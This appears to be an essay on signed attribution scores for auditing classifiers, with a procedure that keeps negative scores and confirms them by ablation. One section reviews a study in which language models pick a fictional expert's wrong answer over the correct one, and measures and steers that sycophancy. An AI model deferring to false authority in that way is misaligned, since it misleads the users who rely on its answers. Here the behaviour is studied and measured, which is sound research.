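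A feature listed as "COPD exacerbation" (a flare-up of lung disease), which averages +0.15, is probably mislabeled. Its fuller description is worsening or new symptoms, and its sample text mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor. Ablation can confirm that such a feature raises the predicted risk, but someone has to read the notes to find out what the feature responds to.

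### Positive scores in a study of sycophancy

The most detailed defence of positive-only scoring comes from Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave five language models multiple-choice questions along with a fictional expert's claim that a wrong answer was correct. A response was sycophantic if the model chose the expert's answer and resistant if it chose the correct one. They computed IG scores for the logit of the chosen answer and then the share of the positive scores that fell on the expert's text:

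$$\text{authority share}=\frac{\text{positive scores on the expert's text}}{\text{positive scores on the expert's text and the question}}$$

The share was higher for sycophantic responses in 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 24.

Their first reason for ignoring negative scores is that they wanted to know what pushed the model towards its answer. Positive scores address that legitimate question, but people auditing a toxicity classifier usually also need to know what pushed the model away from its answer.

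The second reason is that the largest negative scores fell on punctuation, formatting and function words such as "the" and "of". No word about the expert's standing or the subject of the question was among the top 25 negative tokens for any model. However, the positive scores had a similar problem. The first token of the prompt, which was part of the framing text, had the highest score in up to 37% of a model's responses. In one example, nine of the ten highest-scored tokens came from the framing text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore left the framing text out of the share, and an audit could leave out negative scores on structural tokens in the same way.

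If the negative scores on punctuation are errors, dropping them doesn't make the remaining scores accurate. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so if a comma wrongly gets −5 instead of 0, the other tokens' scores total 5 too much, and some of that excess may be in the positive scores that the auditor keeps. The punctuation scores could also be faithful, since a model may respond to punctuation. Ablation can usually show whether it does, with one extra run per token.

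An auditor also cannot assume that function words are unimportant, because "not" is one and it reverses the meaning of "good". And the suppressive words in the toxicity example are ordinary vocabulary.

The third reason is that shares of the net sum were unstable, because the net sum can be close to 0. This problem also applies here, as the 400% for "idiot" shows, but dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids it just as well and keeps the suppressive words.

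Nguyen and colleagues also report that positive-only shares separated the two kinds of response significantly in 57 of 75 comparisons, while net shares did so in 31. A share can be good at separating responses without measuring influence accurately, and positive-only shares of the chosen answer have a built-in tendency to separate them. Suppose the expert's claim always adds 2 to the logit of the claimed answer minus that of the correct one:

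| Effect of the question | Response | Scores relative to the chosen answer | Authority share, positive scores only | Authority share, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 towards the correct answer | sycophantic | expert +2, question −1 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 towards the correct answer | resistant | expert −2, question +3 | 0% | 40% |

The expert has the same influence in both cases, but the positive-only share drops from 100% to 0% because the expert's text counts against the answer the model chose. Nguyen and colleagues explain only the chosen answer's logit, without subtracting another answer's. If the claim has no effect on the correct answer's logit, the expert's text scores 0 in the resistant case and the share is again 0%. Real prompts have many tokens with mixed signs, so the shares will be less extreme, but some of the reported difference could arise this way. Explaining the claimed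 answer's logit minus the correct answer's logit for every response would remove this effect.

Nguyen and colleagues then used the five tokens with the highest positive scores in each sycophantic prompt to compute a change to the model's activations. Applying the change reduced sycophancy in every combination, from 96% to 25% in the best case. This may be weaker support for the choice of tokens than it seems, because in the best results for four of the five models the rate ended up between 24% and 26%, and a model that picked one of the four answers at random would match the expert's claim 25% of the time. The change may have made the models resist the expert, or stopped them from answering the question properly. Their accuracy after the change would distinguish the two.

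### Negative scores that carry information

In some tasks, the negative attribution scores are the useful ones. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, looked for wrong words in image captions. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, so a wrong word should lower the score. They started from an existing attribution method and removed the step that sets negative values to 0. They also averaged the attribution scores from successive layers instead of multiplying them, because two negatives would multiply to a positive.

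The method was tested on captions in which someone had replaced one object with a similar one. The word it scored lowest was the wrong one in 84% of captions on one benchmark and 72% on another. A rival system that also used reference captions found the wrong word in 40% and 45%. On model-written captions that people had checked for errors, the method was right 35% of the time, compared with 20% for the rival.

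The benchmarks record which word is wrong but not how much it lowered CLIP's score, so this isn't a direct test of faithfulness. CLIP also isn't a text classifier. But if negative scores were mostly noise, the lowest-scored word would rarely have been the planted error.

### Tests that favour one-sided methods

A developer who chooses an attribution method by its test results may unintentionally discard the suppressive words. Suppose method A gives our comment its exact scores, except that it wrongly gives "go" +0.3. Method B gives "idiot" and "you" their exact scores and everything else 0. In a test that checks only positive scores, 91% of A's positive total is on the right words (3.0 out of 3.3), compared with 100% of B's, so B scores higher even though it misses both polite words. Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness also fail to detect this omission if they remove only the highest-scored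 words, because both methods rank "idiot" and "you" first.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show how much this can matter. They set the weights of image networks by hand so that each network counted pixels of certain colours. Pixels of the target colour raised its probability and pixels of rival colours lowered it, so the correct sign for each pixel was known. Attribution methods passed if they scored at least 0.5 on a measure combining precision and recall.

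DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, passed when the test ignored signs but failed when it checked positive and negative contributions separately. It found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Three other methods return only positive contributions by design. Zhang and colleagues tested them only on positive pixels, and all three passed. That is fair to those methods, but someone comparing which methods passed could pick one of them for an audit that needs negative scores.

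An audit should test both signs and report the results separately. For the toxic output, removing the words with the highest positive scores should lower the logit, and removing those with the most negative scores should raise it. In the toy comment, the first removal lowers the logit by 3.0 and the second raises it by 2.4. Method A would pass both tests. The second test wouldn't apply to Method B, because it gives no word a negative score.

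### A procedure for auditors

The following steps apply when the auditor can run the classifier as often as she likes. Some are based on experiments, others only on argument.

1. **Fix the output and the baseline.** Explain the toxic logit minus the harmless logit for every comment, including those labelled harmless. The case for this is algebraic, since switching outputs reverses signs. There is experimental evidence for taking care over the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' image networks, IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background, which was only slightly lighter. For text, the auditor should run a second baseline and mark any word whose sign changes.

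2. **Keep the sign.** Add up the signed scores of a word's embedding coordinates and of its pieces, without squaring or taking absolute values. This is a matter of arithmetic, because no later step can recover a lost sign. Nam and colleagues' results are some evidence that the negative scores are worth keeping.

3. **Rank by magnitude and print the sign next to each score.** The argument is that an ignored word should never rank above one that changed the verdict. Mu and Chen's test supports the ranking itself for SAE features near the end of a network. The evidence for words is weaker, which is why the next steps are necessary.

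4. **Report both totals.** Give the baseline's logit, the positive total, the negative total and the final logit, and check that they add up. For a set of documents, give each feature's mean positive part, its mean negative part, and the number of documents with each sign. This step rests on argument. It prevents cancellation, but the totals are only as accurate as the scores in them.

5. **Confirm the top features of each sign by ablation.** Five positive and five negative features take ten extra runs. The evidence for this step is strong, because gradient methods have often given the top feature the wrong sign in transformers. If the score and the ablation effect disagree, report both. The score may be wrong, or the feature may interact with another one.

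6. **Test pairs for interaction.** Keep the rest of the comment in place and compute each pair's interaction, which is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. Ten features make 45 pairs. In a short comment it is better to test every pair of words, because two words that substitute for each other can both have a gradient × input score of 0 and never reach the top ten. The argument for this step is exact, but how often such pairs decide real verdicts is an empirical question that the toy examples can't answer.

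The last step can change the auditor's advice. "Please" and "thanks" don't interact in the linear toy model, but their interaction is 2.4 in the version where politeness lowers the logit only once. Both models have the same totals, +3.0 and −2.4, but if the developer makes the classifier ignore "thanks", the linear model will label the comment toxic and the other won't, because "please" still lowers the logit by the full amount.
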